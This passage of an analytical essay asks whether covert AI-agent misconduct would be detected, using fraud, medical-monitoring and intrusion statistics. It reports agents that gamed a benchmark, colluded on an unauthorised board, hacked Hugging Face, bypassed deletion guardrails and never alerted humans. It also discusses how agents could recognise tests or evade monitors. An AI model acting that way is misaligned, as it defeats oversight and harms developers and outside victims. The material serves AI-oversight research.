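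Statisticians later asked whether routine monitoring could have raised the alarm. Spiegelhalter and Best (2004), in *Shipman's statistical legacy*, describe a method called a cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, one of the industrial quality-control techniques that statisticians have adapted for medicine. It keeps a running score for each doctor that rises when more patients die than expected. In a simple version designed to detect a doubled death rate, the score changes each year by:

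ln 2 × (observed deaths) − (expected deaths)

If the score falls below zero, it resets to zero. If it passes a set threshold, it raises an alarm.

Suppose a doctor is expected to lose 10 patients a year but loses 16. One such year proves little, because about 1 in 20 innocent doctors would have a year that bad by chance. The score rises by 0.693 × 16 − 10 ≈ 1.1. After three such years it reaches 3.3, which would pass a threshold of 3, and fewer than 1 in 500 innocent doctors would have 48 or more deaths over three years. The method works without suspicion of the doctor or anyone reading a medical record, but it depends on repeated misconduct, so a doctor who murdered one patient would almost certainly escape it.

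Spiegelhalter and three colleagues applied a version of this method to Shipman's case in 2003 and found that it could have raised an alarm at the end of 1985. By then he had killed about 64 people, and he was not arrested for another 13 years. The alarm was possible only in theory, because nobody at the time had the necessary data on death rates among individual doctors' patients.

Aylin, Best and colleagues (2003), in *Following Shipman*, tested the idea on a larger group, using deaths from 1993 to 1999 among the patients of 1,009 family doctors. They set the threshold to give a 97% detection rate and a 5% false-alarm rate, and 33 doctors crossed it, including Shipman. Spiegelhalter and Best show results from the same project in which only Shipman and 11 other doctors crossed a presumably stricter threshold. Those 11 had many patients in care homes, which probably explained their high death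 rates.

At those rates, monitoring all of the roughly 27,000 family doctors in England and Wales would have flagged about 320 to 880 of them over seven years. Nearly all would have been innocent, so Spiegelhalter and Best recommend the charts only as a screening tool, with cautious further checks before anyone accuses a doctor. The charts also become less sensitive if patients register with a practice rather than a doctor, because colleagues' normal death rates can mask one doctor's high rate.

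Analysts have since used the same kind of chart on hospitals, where it did start a real investigation. Since 2007, a system at Imperial College London has checked death rates every month for 122 diagnoses and procedures at England's general acute hospitals. *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system*, a study by the group behind the system, credits its alerts with a critical role in triggering the first investigation into Stafford Hospital. That investigation found severe failings in emergency care and eventually led to a public inquiry. The group has an interest in the system's reputation, and other concerns may also have played a part. But if its account is right, a scheduled check of routine data prompted the first investigation, which contradicts the narrow reading of the necessity claim.

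### Surprise audits

Organisations that carry out surprise audits tend to lose less to fraud. In ACFE's 2026 data, the median loss was $74,000 at organisations that had surprise audits when the fraud took place and $149,000 at those that did not. The median fraud lasted 8 months with surprise audits and 16 months without them.

All 18 of the anti-fraud controls that ACFE studied were associated with lower losses, including some that don't involve searching for fraud. A code of conduct was associated with the same 50% reduction as surprise audits, and an employee support programme with a 36% reduction. The most likely explanation is that well-run organisations have many controls at once, so the figure for each control includes the effects of the others. We therefore can't conclude that surprise audits halve losses.

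Size may also matter. Among organisations with at least 100 employees, 52% had surprise audits, compared with 16% of smaller ones. All the other controls were also more common in larger organisations.

ACFE's data also include only discovered frauds. If surprise audits mostly catch small frauds that would otherwise have stayed hidden, they would lower the median loss among known cases without preventing any large ones. They could also deter employees from stealing, because an auditor might arrive on any day. To test these explanations, organisations would have to introduce surprise audits at randomly chosen sites and compare the results with those at other sites.

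### Whether a reader must know what to look for

The main objection to searching without a trigger is that someone with no lead does not know what to look for and may miss a covert run that resembles ordinary work. When Anthropic's staff searched their old runs, they already knew from OpenAI's disclosure what kind of event to look for.

Computer-security teams also search for intruders without an alert or other evidence of a break-in, a practice known as threat hunting. Analysts usually begin with a guess about how an intruder might behave, such as logging in with a stolen password from an unfamiliar place, and then search the logs for signs of it. The guess has to be a good one, because a search for logins with stolen passwords can easily miss an intruder who got in some other way.

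The medical cases suggest that readers can often work from something less specific than a lead. In each case the search depended mainly on knowing what normal records look like. The chart readers had a list of general cues and did not know which injury they would find. Carlisle looked for patterns that real measurements rarely produce. For the CUSUM charts, statisticians needed only the number of deaths and a reasonable estimate of how many to expect.

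In the Shipman case, a description of the suspected wrongdoing may even have hindered the investigation. The health authority's adviser had a list of features the deaths were supposed to share. When he found that some deaths lacked some of these features, he concluded there was no pattern. Nobody had told him that Shipman's patients were dying several times as often as the neighbouring practice's, and the inquiry thought he might have kept a more open mind if he had known.

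A developer could make similar comparisons for agents by recording how often runs of each type contact outside addresses, use passwords or change files they were not asked to change, and then examining the runs that depart furthest from the norm. It could also add up small departures over many runs of the same model, as a CUSUM chart does over years, which might reveal a pattern too slight to notice in any one transcript.

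This only helps if covert activity differs from normal activity in something the developer measures. If agents have misbehaved in the same way since the developer began keeping records, the misbehaviour will be part of the norm. Ioannidis's point about skilful manipulators also applies here. An agent that leaves records much like those of honest work could pass every such comparison, however many transcripts the developer checks.

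## The view that no covert actor can avoid every trigger

People who hold this view doubt that any covert actor can avoid triggers indefinitely, because even a small monthly risk adds up over time and across many copies of an agent. An agent whose records look innocent could still be discovered by chance. If its behaviour changes anything in the world, somebody may notice the change without opening a log.

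### Triggers outside the actor's control

In 2024 the software developer Andres Freund was running speed tests when he noticed that failed remote logins were using too much processor time. He traced the problem to the file-compression program XZ, which contained a backdoor (hidden code that lets an intruder in). *How the XZ backdoor works* (Alden, 2024) describes a sophisticated attack in several parts that one of XZ's maintainers introduced, probably under an alias. However careful the maintainer was, they could not control who would measure the performance of failed logins.

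People harmed by an AI agent can also notice the effects without checking a log. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), a study that uses open sources to detect AI incidents, describes coding agents that got around guardrails against deleting files, and important files were lost. Agents can also overload a system until it fails, as OpenAI's agents did to an internal server in early July 2026, and staff then want to know why.

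Other actors' mistakes can also trigger an investigation. OpenAI traced the Hugging Face break-in to its own agents after an alert about activity that was not part of the break-in. Anthropic searched its old test runs after OpenAI's disclosure.

Scrutiny can also come years later. In April 2026 the security company SentinelOne described fast16, sabotage software that attackers had used in 2005. According to SecurityWeek, SentinelOne's researchers were looking for the first Windows malware to use the programming language Lua when they found a file that referred to fast16. The name had already appeared in a leak of hacking tools from the US National Security Agency (NSA). Fast16's makers could not have planned for the leak or for a search for early Lua malware.

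These cases prove that outside triggers happen, but say little about how often.

### How small risks add up

Suppose a covert actor has a chance *p* of setting off a trigger each month, whatever happened in earlier months. Then:

P(unnoticed after *t* months) = (1 − *p*)^*t*

If *p* is 2%, 98% of such actors remain unnoticed after one month, 78% after a year, and 30% (0.98^60) after 60 months. If ten copies of an agent each run an independent 2% monthly risk, the chance that all ten remain unnoticed falls to 30% after only six months.

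Not every trigger leads to a reconstruction. The earlier illustration assumed that the records are intact in 80% of cases and that readers recognise what they show in 70% of those. At those rates, investigators would reconstruct about 39 of the 70 cases in every 100 that set off a trigger within 60 months.

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, built a similar model for human secrets. Each of *N* conspirators has a yearly chance *p* of exposing the secret, on purpose or by accident, and:

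P(exposed by year *t*) = 1 − e^(−*φt*), where *φ* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

Discovery by outsiders would add to this. Grimes estimated *p* from three exposed scandals. The estimate was about 4 in a million for both the NSA's PRISM surveillance programme and the Tuskegee study, which withheld treatment from men with syphilis, and 245 in a million for flawed forensic work at the FBI.

With 1,200 conspirators, the chance of exposure within ten years is about 5% at the lowest of those estimates and 92% at the highest. Grimes acknowledges that relying on exposed conspiracies may make the estimates too high. He thinks his other assumptions, such as counting all 30,000 NSA employees as people who knew about PRISM, more than compensate for this.

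Wijk and colleagues found that roughly the same number of OpenAI's agents, 1,200, used the unauthorised message board where they planned the Hugging Face attack. But Grimes's model depends on people giving secrets away, and these agents did not report one another. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, says in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Inside the OpenAI agent swarm that hacked Hugging Face* that the agents barely considered notifying humans, and decided against it whenever they did. The host, Dwarkesh Patel, suggests that agents built on the same model and given similar prompts tend to make the same choices.

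If so, the risks from ten copies are not independent. When one copy does nothing that attracts attention, the others probably don't either, and the total risk grows more slowly than the formula predicts. But because the copies are similar, an investigator who catches one knows what to search for in the records of all the others.

### What an actor can know about checks

If a developer chooses which transcripts to read at random, an agent that knows the sampling rate still cannot tell whether anyone will read a particular transcript. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) calculates how much protection this kind of uncertainty gives. In its example, a company gives a coding assistant 1,000 tests before using it for 10,000 real tasks, and rejects the assistant if even one test reveals deliberately insecure code.

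An assistant that writes such code in a fixed 1% of tasks has less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of passing. This is the simplest form of the accumulation argument, and it assumes that the assistant does not adjust to the tests.

Now suppose the assistant can choose how often to misbehave but cannot distinguish tests from real tasks. If it gains nothing by behaving well, its best choice is to misbehave about once in 1,000 tasks. It then has a 37% chance of passing the tests and, if it passes, writes insecure code about 10 times in the 10,000 real tasks. An assistant that passed while misbehaving at the fixed 1% rate would write insecure code about 100 times. The unpredictable tests therefore catch most such assistants and limit the damage from the rest.

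This protection disappears if the assistant can always recognise a test, because it can then behave well in every test and badly afterwards. Adding more tests would not help. A random sample of real work is harder to anticipate because it has no separate test stage to recognise.

OpenAI's agents provide some evidence of how well AI systems predict scrutiny. They were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a program through a specified flaw and retrieve a piece of data as proof. Many had impossible tasks because the flaw could not be exploited. Within hours, agents on the message board had worked out how to produce the correct data without breaking in.

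According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents did not simply submit the data, because they had read the ExploitGym paper and inferred that an AI judge would check their transcripts to see how they had obtained it. OpenAI had not implemented that check, so submitting the data directly would have worked. Instead, hundreds of agents spent days trying to satisfy or deceive the nonexistent judge. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

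These agents predicted scrutiny poorly. They wrongly assumed that OpenAI's system matched a published description, and the mistake led them to do something far more conspicuous than submitting a false answer. This supports the third view, since a covert actor that overestimates scrutiny may create new evidence while trying to deal with it. The case is less encouraging about deterrence, because the agents expected someone to check their work and responded by trying to defeat the check.

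However, this was one episode, driven mainly by one internal model, and the agents shared a source and a message board, so their error is closer to a single mistake than to 1,200 separate ones. Later agents may also have better information. Developers train models on much of the public internet, as Kovařík and colleagues note, and that now includes detailed accounts of this incident. An agent that knew which checks its developer actually ran would not repeat the mistake.

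### Unequal risk among actors

The steady 2% risk conceals an important assumption, which is that every actor faces the same risk. Suppose instead that half the actors face a 4% monthly risk and the other half face none. The average starts at 2% as before, but after 60 months:

Share unnoticed = (0.5 × 0.96^60) + (0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.04 + 0.50 = 54%

The two cases look similar at first and then separate:

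| Months | Unnoticed if everyone faces 2% | Unnoticed if half face 4% and half face none | Average monthly risk among those still unnoticed in the mixed group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 2% |
| 12 | 78% | 81% | 1.5% |
| 24 | 62% | 69% | 1.1% |
| 60 | 30% | 54% | 0.3% |
| 120 | 9% | 50% | 0.03% |

The average risk falls because triggers remove the careless actors. After 60 months, more than nine in ten of those remaining are careful actors, who face no risk.

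This is the sceptics' best reply to the accumulation argument, because it also explains why the known cases look so reassuring. Investigators know only about actors from the careless half. If they used those cases to estimate the risk of detection, they would get about 4% a month and conclude that only 9% of actors go unnoticed for five years. The true figure is 54%, and studying more known cases would not correct the error.

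Grimes's model has the same weakness. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, a later paper that uses the model, describes exposure as "memoryless", meaning that a secret's chance of surviving another year does not depend on how long it has already lasted. That may be true of each secret separately, but it is false of a mixed group, because a secret that has lasted 20 years is more likely to be well kept.

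Supporters of the third view can fairly object that accidents and leaks keep anyone's risk from being exactly zero, but the reply does not require zero risk. If the careful half face a risk of 0.2% a month and the others 3.8%, 49% remain unnoticed after 60 months. That share would take about 21 years, instead of five, to fall to 30%, so the claim that everyone eventually sets off a trigger would be true but of little practical use.

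A random check of transcripts can make the risks more equal. Suppose the developer adds one that gives every actor a further 1% chance of discovery each month. In the original mixed group, the share unnoticed after 60 months then falls from 54% to 30%, the same as if everyone had faced a 2% risk from the start. This works only if reviewers can recognise covert activity in the careful actors' transcripts, and some of those actors may be hard to notice because their transcripts look innocent.

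Nobody knows how much the risks vary among real AI agents. They probably vary little among copies of one model in one company's systems, and much more across companies with different monitoring. There is also no good reason to assume that the careful group makes up half of the agents.

### Discovery that comes too late

An actor may need less than five years. OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face's production systems and carried out their attack there in about three days. At a steady 2% monthly risk of setting off a trigger, 94% of actors would remain unnoticed for three months, and half would last nearly three years. The monthly risk would have to be about 54% for 90% of them to set off a trigger within three months.

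Late discovery can help investigators prevent a repeat, but it does nothing for people who have already suffered irreversible harm. Shipman was arrested only after he had killed more than 200 patients. Similarly, a developer that learns of a stolen copy of its model a year later has no reliable way to get every copy back. The prospect of late discovery might deter some actors, but only those with something to lose, such as a human thief who could go to prison years after a theft. An agent's run may have ended before anyone reads its transcript.

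The total chance of exposure can also stop growing. Suppose an agent acts once, leaves no trace except in company records, and faces a 2% risk of being noticed each month while those records exist. If the company deletes them after a year, the agent has a 78% chance of never being noticed. Grimes considered a similar problem, in which the people who know about a single past event gradually die. His 2016 formula makes the total chance of exposure fall after a few decades, which cannot be right because exposure is permanent. The later paper adds up the risk over time, so the total can level off but never fall.

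Some effects also look like ordinary errors. The Hacker News (2026) reports that fast16 tampered with high-precision calculation software to make its results inaccurate. An engineer who gets a wrong answer has many innocent explanations to consider before sabotage, and researchers did not document fast16 until 21 years after its use. A flaw that a coding agent introduces on purpose can also pass for a bug.

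Kovařík and colleagues include this possibility in their model by giving the AI a harmful action that the evaluator cannot tell apart from good behaviour. A misaligned AI then never has a reason to behave well. The company cannot detect this action however many tests it runs, because the harm never counts as a failed test. The accumulation argument has the same limit, since an effect that nobody recognises adds nothing to the monthly risk.

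### Whether the next warning will be as clear

Since METR's report came out in August 2026, Cotra has said on the podcast that the Hugging Face attack "might be the clearest warning shot we ever get" of AI systems escaping human control.

The argument begins with the odd fact that the agents carried out difficult, coordinated work over several days yet took almost no interest in whether humans were watching. Agents that gained control of an OpenAI computing cluster on 19 July were so "loud" that security staff noticed and quickly shut them down.

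Cotra doubts that this indifference will last. The same models can discuss people's relationships and motives in detail as chatbots, so they are able to think about human observers. They also seem to have planned their projects around what they had read about the scoring. Cotra thinks that if they had read that humans would review their work, they would probably have made an equally ambitious effort to deal with the review. Later models may pay more attention to people anyway, for example because developers include more human judgement in their training.

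The other part of the argument concerns where the harm occurs. Hugging Face was an outside company that could detect an attack and announce it publicly, and Cotra points out that the agents did not particularly need to attack it. Agents that secretly used a developer's computers, or corrupted the training data for its next model, could do much more damage without affecting anyone outside the developer. Even if the developer investigated, altered logs or models that no longer reasoned in English could make the events much harder to understand.

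Developers' responses to an incident might make this worse. Cotra warns that if a company shelves a model that misbehaved and trains its successor slightly differently, the successor may still have the problem without showing it. Over several generations, this would have the same effect as in the table's mixed group, because developers would be removing the models whose misbehaviour was easiest to notice.

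In the accumulation argument's terms, Cotra predicts that the monthly risk of being noticed will fall. If it starts at 2% and halves every year, 63% of actors remain unnoticed after 60 months, and about 62% are never noticed. Small risks add up to near certainty only if they do not shrink too quickly. Cotra accepts that more time would give people more chances to notice covert agents, but says it is "not obvious" that doubling the time would be enough.

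This is a forecast, and the July agents' behaviour only partly supports it. Their response to the imaginary judge is good evidence that agents can organise a large effort around the scrutiny they expect. It is much less certain that they would be as persistent about human scrutiny, or any good at predicting it. Cotra's point about outside victims depends less on such guesses. If covert activity stays inside the company that built the agent, no other company will report a break-in, and the developer will have to rely on its own staff and checks to find it.

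## How fraud and intrusions come to light, and how many never do

Employers depend mostly on their own staff and checks to find fraud, as an AI developer would if its agents misbehaved only on its own systems. Tips have been the most common way frauds are discovered in every edition of ACFE's study since 1996. The full figures are much more evenly balanced on whether investigators have to wait for a trigger, although the lead held by tips seems to suggest that they do.

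### How employers first learn of a fraud

For the 2026 study, ACFE surveyed certified fraud examiners between July and September 2025. Each examiner described the largest occupational fraud they had investigated since January 2024. A case counted only if the investigation was complete and the examiner was reasonably sure who had committed the fraud. Of 10,276 responses, 2,402 were usable, covering 143 countries and territories.

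| How the fraud first came to light | Share of cases | Median length of the fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Tip | 43% | 12 months |
| Internal audit | 15% | 12 months |
| Management review | 13% | 12 months |
| Document examination | 5% | 12 months |
| Account reconciliation | 5% | 8 months |
| Other | 5% | – |
| Accident | 4% | 12 months |
| Automated monitoring of transactions or data | 3% | 7 months |
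| Surveillance | 2% | 6 months |
| Notice from the police | 2% | 24 months |
| External audit | 2% | 18 months |
| Confession | 1% | 14 months |

Internal audit, management review, document examination, account reconciliation, automated monitoring and surveillance are all routine checks, at least in principle. Together they uncovered 43% of cases, the same share as tips, and external audits bring the routine total to 45%. Tips, accidental discovery, notification by police and confessions together uncovered 50%, and the remaining 5% came to light in other ways.

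Tips are the largest single source of detection, but if a trigger has to exist before the check and independently of it, only about half of these frauds came to light through one. On that narrow definition, detecting fraud does not require a trigger, and it is unclear whether detection usually starts with one.

Some of the routine findings may have been prompted by something the survey did not record. An internal auditor might choose a department because of a rumour, and a manager might reread an employee's expenses after seeing their new car. But even if a third of the routine findings began this way, routine checks would still account for 30% of cases.

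The balance also varies by region. In Western Europe, routine checks (including external audits) found 50% of the frauds and tips found 38%. In the Asia-Pacific region, routine checks found 34% and tips found 52%. The samples are small, at 161 and 143 cases, but the gap suggests that the share of frauds that depend on a tip probably varies with how thoroughly organisations check and how willing people are to speak up.

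Most of these fraudsters tried to hide what they were doing; examiners reported no concealment in only 11% of cases. Routine checks therefore do sometimes catch people who falsify or destroy records.

The fastest methods were surveillance, which detected frauds after a median of 6 months, and automated monitoring, which took 7. Frauds that came to light through the police had lasted 24 months. ACFE concludes that active methods can uncover fraud up to four times faster than passive ones. But internal audit and management review, the two routine methods that found the most frauds, took 12 months, the same as tips. The three methods that took less than 12 months found only 10% of the frauds between them.

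The methods also catch different kinds of fraud. Monitoring software can detect an unusual payment soon after it happens, but it may never detect a bribe that a supplier pays into an employee's private account. The police often find a fraud while investigating something else, and by then it may be large and old. Installing monitoring software would therefore not necessarily let an employer find that kind of fraud in 7 months instead of 24.

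### What a count of known frauds leaves out

ACFE's case selection could have distorted these shares in either direction. Tips often name a person, so investigations that begin with a tip may be more likely to identify a culprit and qualify for the study. But 22% of respondents were internal auditors, who presumably reported many frauds that internal audits had found. ACFE also asked each examiner for their largest case, which left out many small frauds, including some that software stopped in the first week.

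A more serious problem is that the study includes only frauds that were discovered. Suppose examiners in two countries have each investigated 100 frauds, with exactly the shares in the table, but another 10 frauds remain hidden in one country and another 900 in the other. The survey would give the same results in both, although 91% of frauds are discovered in the first country and 10% in the second. A breakdown of the known cases therefore can't settle the evasion claim.

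The same problem affects the durations. A third of the known frauds lasted six months or less, and 5% lasted more than five years. The survey omits frauds that were still running undetected when it closed, and some of those will have lasted much longer than the 12-month median. The median for all frauds could therefore be considerably longer.

ACFE acknowledges that deception and concealment may make the true extent of fraud impossible to measure fully.

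### How organisations learn of intruders

Computer intrusions, most of which are carried out by outsiders, offer another comparison. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) covers attacks that the Google-owned security company investigated in 2025. Kutscher (2026) writes in *M-Trends 2026* that the report is based on more than 500,000 hours of work.

Organisations found the first evidence of an intrusion themselves in 52% of cases, up from 43% the year before. An outside party told them in 34% of cases, and the attackers told them in the other 14%.

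Attackers announce themselves mainly because they want money. In 44% of ransomware cases, where criminals typically lock a victim's files and demand payment, victims first learned of the intrusion from the attackers. A covert AI agent would usually have no reason to announce itself. Among intrusions that attackers did not announce, organisations found 60% themselves and learned of the other 40% from outsiders.

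The 52% measures how often organisations noticed an intrusion before outsiders did, not how often they found one without a trigger. An organisation can find an intrusion internally because software raised an alert, an employee noticed a slow server, or analysts went looking for intruders without any lead. Only the last clearly counts as a search without a trigger, so the 52% cannot be compared with the 45% of frauds that routine checks found.

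The 34% is more directly relevant to Cotra's worry about activity that never leaves a developer's systems, because even organisations that could afford Mandiant's investigators often learned of an intrusion from someone else.

The median dwell time, from an intruder's entry to their detection, was 14 days. It was 9 days when organisations found the intrusion themselves and 25 days when outsiders told them. It was 122 days for cases involving espionage or North Korean IT workers, who take remote jobs at foreign companies under false identities.

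The overall median had been 11 days the year before. Mandiant attributes the rise to the number of espionage and North Korean IT worker cases, while Kutscher also suggests that attackers are getting better at evading defences. If only the mix of cases changed, an intruder of any given type may be no harder to find than before. Espionage groups did rise from 8% to 16% of the attacker groups that Mandiant observed, which could account for much of the three-day increase.

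The North Korean workers are probably the closest human parallel to a covert AI agent. Their employers gave them access, so they did not need to break in, and much of their daily activity may have looked like ordinary work. Detecting them took about nine times as long as detecting the median intruder, long enough for some routine logs to have expired.

Like the fraud figures, these cover only known cases, so the 122-day median is for those spies and false employees who were eventually found.

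### Estimating the frauds that nobody found

To estimate how many cases stay hidden, researchers need a group in which people looked for them much harder than usual. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) uses Arthur Andersen's former clients as that group. Andersen, one of the five largest accounting firms in the US, audited Enron, an energy company whose accounting scandal broke in late 2001.

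The scandal destroyed Andersen. Its other clients had to find new auditors, who had strong reasons to look for anything Andersen had missed. Journalists, investors and the companies' own directors also became more suspicious.

Dyck and colleagues compared 353 of Andersen's former clients with 2,404 companies that had other auditors. All were publicly traded US companies with more than $750 million in assets. The comparison included only frauds that began before December 2001 and came to light between then and the end of 2003. Companies could not have expected the extra scrutiny when they began these frauds, so it could not have deterred them.

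The aim was to estimate the detection likelihood, which is the share of all frauds, known and unknown, that are ever found. Let *F* mean that a company commits fraud and *C* that someone catches it. In either group:

P(*F* and *C*) = P(*F*) × P(*C* given *F*)

Researchers can observe the left-hand side, which is the share of companies caught committing fraud. They cannot observe either factor on the right. But they can write the equation once for each group and divide one by the other:

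(share caught under normal scrutiny) ÷ (share caught under heightened scrutiny) = [P(*F*) × P(*C* given *F*) under normal scrutiny] ÷ [P(*F*) × P(*C* given *F*) under heightened scrutiny]

Two assumptions simplify this. The first is that fraud was equally common in both groups before Andersen's collapse, so P(*F*) cancels out. The second is that the heightened scrutiny exposed every fraud among Andersen's former clients, so P(*C* given *F*) equals 1 for that group. What remains is:

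Detection likelihood = (share caught under normal scrutiny) ÷ (share caught under heightened scrutiny)

Suppose investigators find fraud at 3% of companies under normal scrutiny and 9% under heightened scrutiny. If fraud is equally common in both groups, another 6% of the companies under normal scrutiny must be committing fraud undetected. The likelihood of detection under normal scrutiny is then 3 ÷ 9, or one in three.

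The study did this for four measures of misconduct:

| Measure | Cases found in both groups | Detection likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Securities fraud that an auditor helped to expose | 21 | 0.29 |
| Corrections to published accounts, excluding clerical errors | 168 | 0.34 |
| All securities fraud in shareholders' class-action lawsuits | 63 | 0.47 |
| Accounting cases brought by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | 59 | 0.52 |

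The evidence is weakest for the SEC cases, where a difference this large between the groups would arise by chance about 7% of the time. Dyck and colleagues put most weight on the first two measures because new auditors were well placed to find those problems. Pooling those two measures gives an estimate that about one fraud in three comes to light (33%, with a 95% confidence interval of 24% to 45%).

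In an average year from 1998 to 2005, 3.4% of large companies were committing securities fraud that later came to light. Dividing by 0.33, the estimated share of frauds that come to light, gives an estimate that about 10% of large companies were committing fraud, with a confidence interval of 7% to 14%.

The 10% depends on a judgement, because it applies a detection likelihood calculated from accounting problems to securities fraud in general. The class-action cases' own figure of 0.47 would give about 7%, but it was not used because it is probably too high. Securities fraud can include hiding a price-fixing scheme from shareholders, which a new auditor is unlikely to discover however carefully they read the accounts, so the second assumption is less plausible for these cases.

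The definition of misconduct matters even more. By the same method, 41% of large companies misreported their accounts in an average year if every error that was not purely clerical is counted. Many of those errors may have been minor.

### Why two-thirds is probably a minimum

The heightened scrutiny almost certainly missed some frauds. If it exposed only 80% of all frauds, the true detection likelihood would be 0.33 × 0.8, or about 0.26, and nearly three-quarters of frauds would stay hidden instead of two-thirds.

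Two other departures from the ideal experiment also make normal detection look better than it is. Enron's collapse made auditors and regulators more watchful everywhere, so the companies in the comparison group were under closer scrutiny than normal. About a quarter of Andersen's former clients may have kept the same lead auditor, who had moved to another firm and might not have wanted to expose their own mistakes. Both problems make the two groups more alike, which raises the ratio.

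This is why the study calls its estimate of hidden fraud a lower bound. But it is a lower bound only if Andersen's clients were no more dishonest than other companies. If they were more dishonest, investigators would have caught more of them even under equal scrutiny, and the estimate of how much fraud stays hidden elsewhere would be too high.

The evidence suggests that Andersen's clients were not unusually prone to fraud. Dyck and colleagues compared the two groups from 1998 to 2000 on eight measures, including statistical scores that predict accounting manipulation, and found no sign that Andersen's clients were worse. They also repeated the main comparison for 2004 to 2006, after the special scrutiny had faded. If Andersen's clients were more prone to fraud, investigators should still have caught more of them. The ratios were 0.98 for SEC cases, 1.12 for corrected accounts and 0.63 for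 class actions, and none differed significantly from 1. But 0.63 is not very close to 1, and with only 53 cases the test could easily have missed a real difference.

Many of the extra frauds might never have been found without the scandal. If the scrutiny had only brought their discovery forward, investigators should have found fewer frauds than usual among Andersen's former clients in the following years, but there was no clear shortfall.

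A harder problem is that these frauds are only alleged. The lawsuits ended in settlements, so no court established that anyone intended to deceive. For the first measure, the study excluded suits that judges dismissed or that settled for less than $3 million. But a new auditor who feared being responsible for the next Enron might have insisted on correcting doubtful figures that another auditor would have accepted. The extra scrutiny would then have produced more false alarms as well as more real discoveries, and the hidden share would be smaller than two-thirds. This problem probably affects corrected accounts most, and they make up most of the cases behind the 0.33.

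Other estimates suggest the study does not greatly exaggerate the problem. It cites a survey in which 169 chief financial officers estimated that 18% of companies manage their earnings to misrepresent performance, and several statistical models that put the rate of fraud between 10% and 18%. One model of a broader kind of manipulation puts the likelihood of detection at only 6%. These studies use different definitions, so they can't confirm the one-in-three figure, but none implies that most misconduct comes to light.

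Detection also seems to depend on whether anyone gains by looking. The estimated likelihood of detecting securities fraud was 0.29 at companies with less than $750 million in assets and 0.47 at larger ones. Lawyers have less reason to sue a company that cannot pay much. Outsiders might likewise gain little from looking into covert activity inside an AI developer.

### How much a scandal elsewhere can uncover

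A scandal at Enron triggered the scrutiny that exposed frauds at other former clients of Andersen, Enron's auditor. A company could therefore have been caught even if it had hidden its fraud perfectly from its own staff, auditor and investors. Like Anthropic's search of its old runs, the case counts against the idea that an actor is safe if its own conduct triggers no investigation.

It also shows how limited such a trigger can be. Andersen's former clients made up only 13% of the companies in the study. If investigators caught every fraud in that group and a third of the frauds elsewhere, then:

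Overall share caught = (0.13 × 1) + (0.87 × 0.33) ≈ 42%

Even after the Enron scandal, 58% of the frauds would have stayed hidden. The scandal made detection much more likely for fraudsters who shared an auditor with Enron, but it had much less effect on the others.

An AI developer could run a cleaner version of this experiment by randomly dividing its agents' runs into two equal groups, monitoring one as usual and having investigators search the other intensively. Random assignment would give the developer no reason to worry that one group contained more misconduct than the other. The developer would still have to assume that the intensive search found everything, so the result would again be a lower bound on what stays hidden.

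The main obstacle is the small number of cases. If normal monitoring finds 3 covert runs and the intensive search finds 12, the estimated detection likelihood is 0.25, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.05 to 0.93. The developer would know that normal monitoring misses something, but not whether it misses a little of the covert activity or nearly all of it. To narrow the interval, the developer would need to search many more runs or combine its results with those of other developers.

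### Who could give a tip about an AI

In ACFE's study, 55% of tips came from employees, 21% from customers and 11% from suppliers, while 14% were anonymous. In all, about a third came from outside the organisation.

Tips about AI agents can also come from outside the developer, such as from customers who lose files or a cloud provider that notices someone misusing its computers. The developer's own staff can report strange behavior, but they often see less of an agent than they would of a human colleague. An employee who shares an office with a fraudster may overhear a phone call or wonder why an invoice is missing, but an engineer who starts 1,000 agents on a Friday and reads their scores on Monday is unlikely to notice anything similar.

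The agents that work alongside a misbehaving agent are in a much better position to notice. In the Hugging Face case, hundreds of them knew about the attack. Wijk and colleagues searched about 1,300 transcripts for any agent that had alerted humans to other agents' misconduct, tried to, or considered it. They found three to six genuine examples of agents considering it, less than half of one percent of the transcripts, and none of those agents alerted anyone.

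Some agents did not tell a human because they thought that reporting was not part of their task. Others saw no easy way to reach a human, though they did not look for one. Some treated the message board as the proper authority. When one agent found a private key exposed in some logs, it asked the other agents on the board to contain the exposure urgently and did not try to tell a person.

Most of the agents also understood that they were doing something wrong, or at least outside their instructions. One agent judged the activity malicious and stayed out of it. Another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because it considered this social engineering, and the agent that had proposed the plan dropped it. But the agents' objections never reached anyone who could have stopped the attack.

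This result gives little reason to expect agents to report each other, but it comes from a single incident in which about 95% of the agents were copies of one experimental model. The AI model that read the transcripts may also have missed some cases, but even if it missed nine out of ten, fewer than 5% of the agents would have considered alerting a human.

The incident also does not show what agents would do if they had an easy way to report misconduct, as human employees often do. In ACFE's study, the median fraud lasted 11 months at organisations with a hotline or another formal reporting system and 17 months at those without. Other controls may explain part of the difference, as with surprise audits. But a developer could easily test whether agents would report misconduct by giving them a reporting tool, telling them that using it is part of their job, and then staging misconduct for them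 to find.

It matters whether the agents that could report are bystanders or accomplices. About half of the known frauds involved more than one perpetrator, but the median length was 12 months whether a fraud had one perpetrator, two, or three or more. Larger groups may have been better at getting around controls, which would cancel out the added risk that someone would talk. Over 90% of the agents already using the message board when the Hugging Face attack began went on to join the attack, so few bystanders remained.

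### What detection would look like without tips

ACFE attributes 43% of fraud discoveries to tips, but it records only the method that first uncovered each fraud. If an employee who reported a fraud in March had kept quiet, an auditor might have found it in September. A developer that received no tips about AI would therefore not necessarily make 43% fewer discoveries.

Suppose each method has a steady, independent chance of finding a fraud each month. A median time to detection of 12 months then implies a total monthly chance of about 5.6%. Tips account for 43% of that chance, so without them it falls to 3.2% and the median rises to 21 months. If only tips from insiders disappear, the monthly chance is about 4% and the median is 17 months.

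These figures are probably too optimistic. Tips exposed some frauds that auditors would never have found, because nothing in the accounts looked wrong. The calculation also covers only frauds that somebody eventually discovered, and it assumes that the misconduct continues until then. Many agents finish their work within days. A nine-month delay might not matter much for a theft that an employee repeats every month, but an agent's run would be long over, and the developer might no longer have a reason to look at it.

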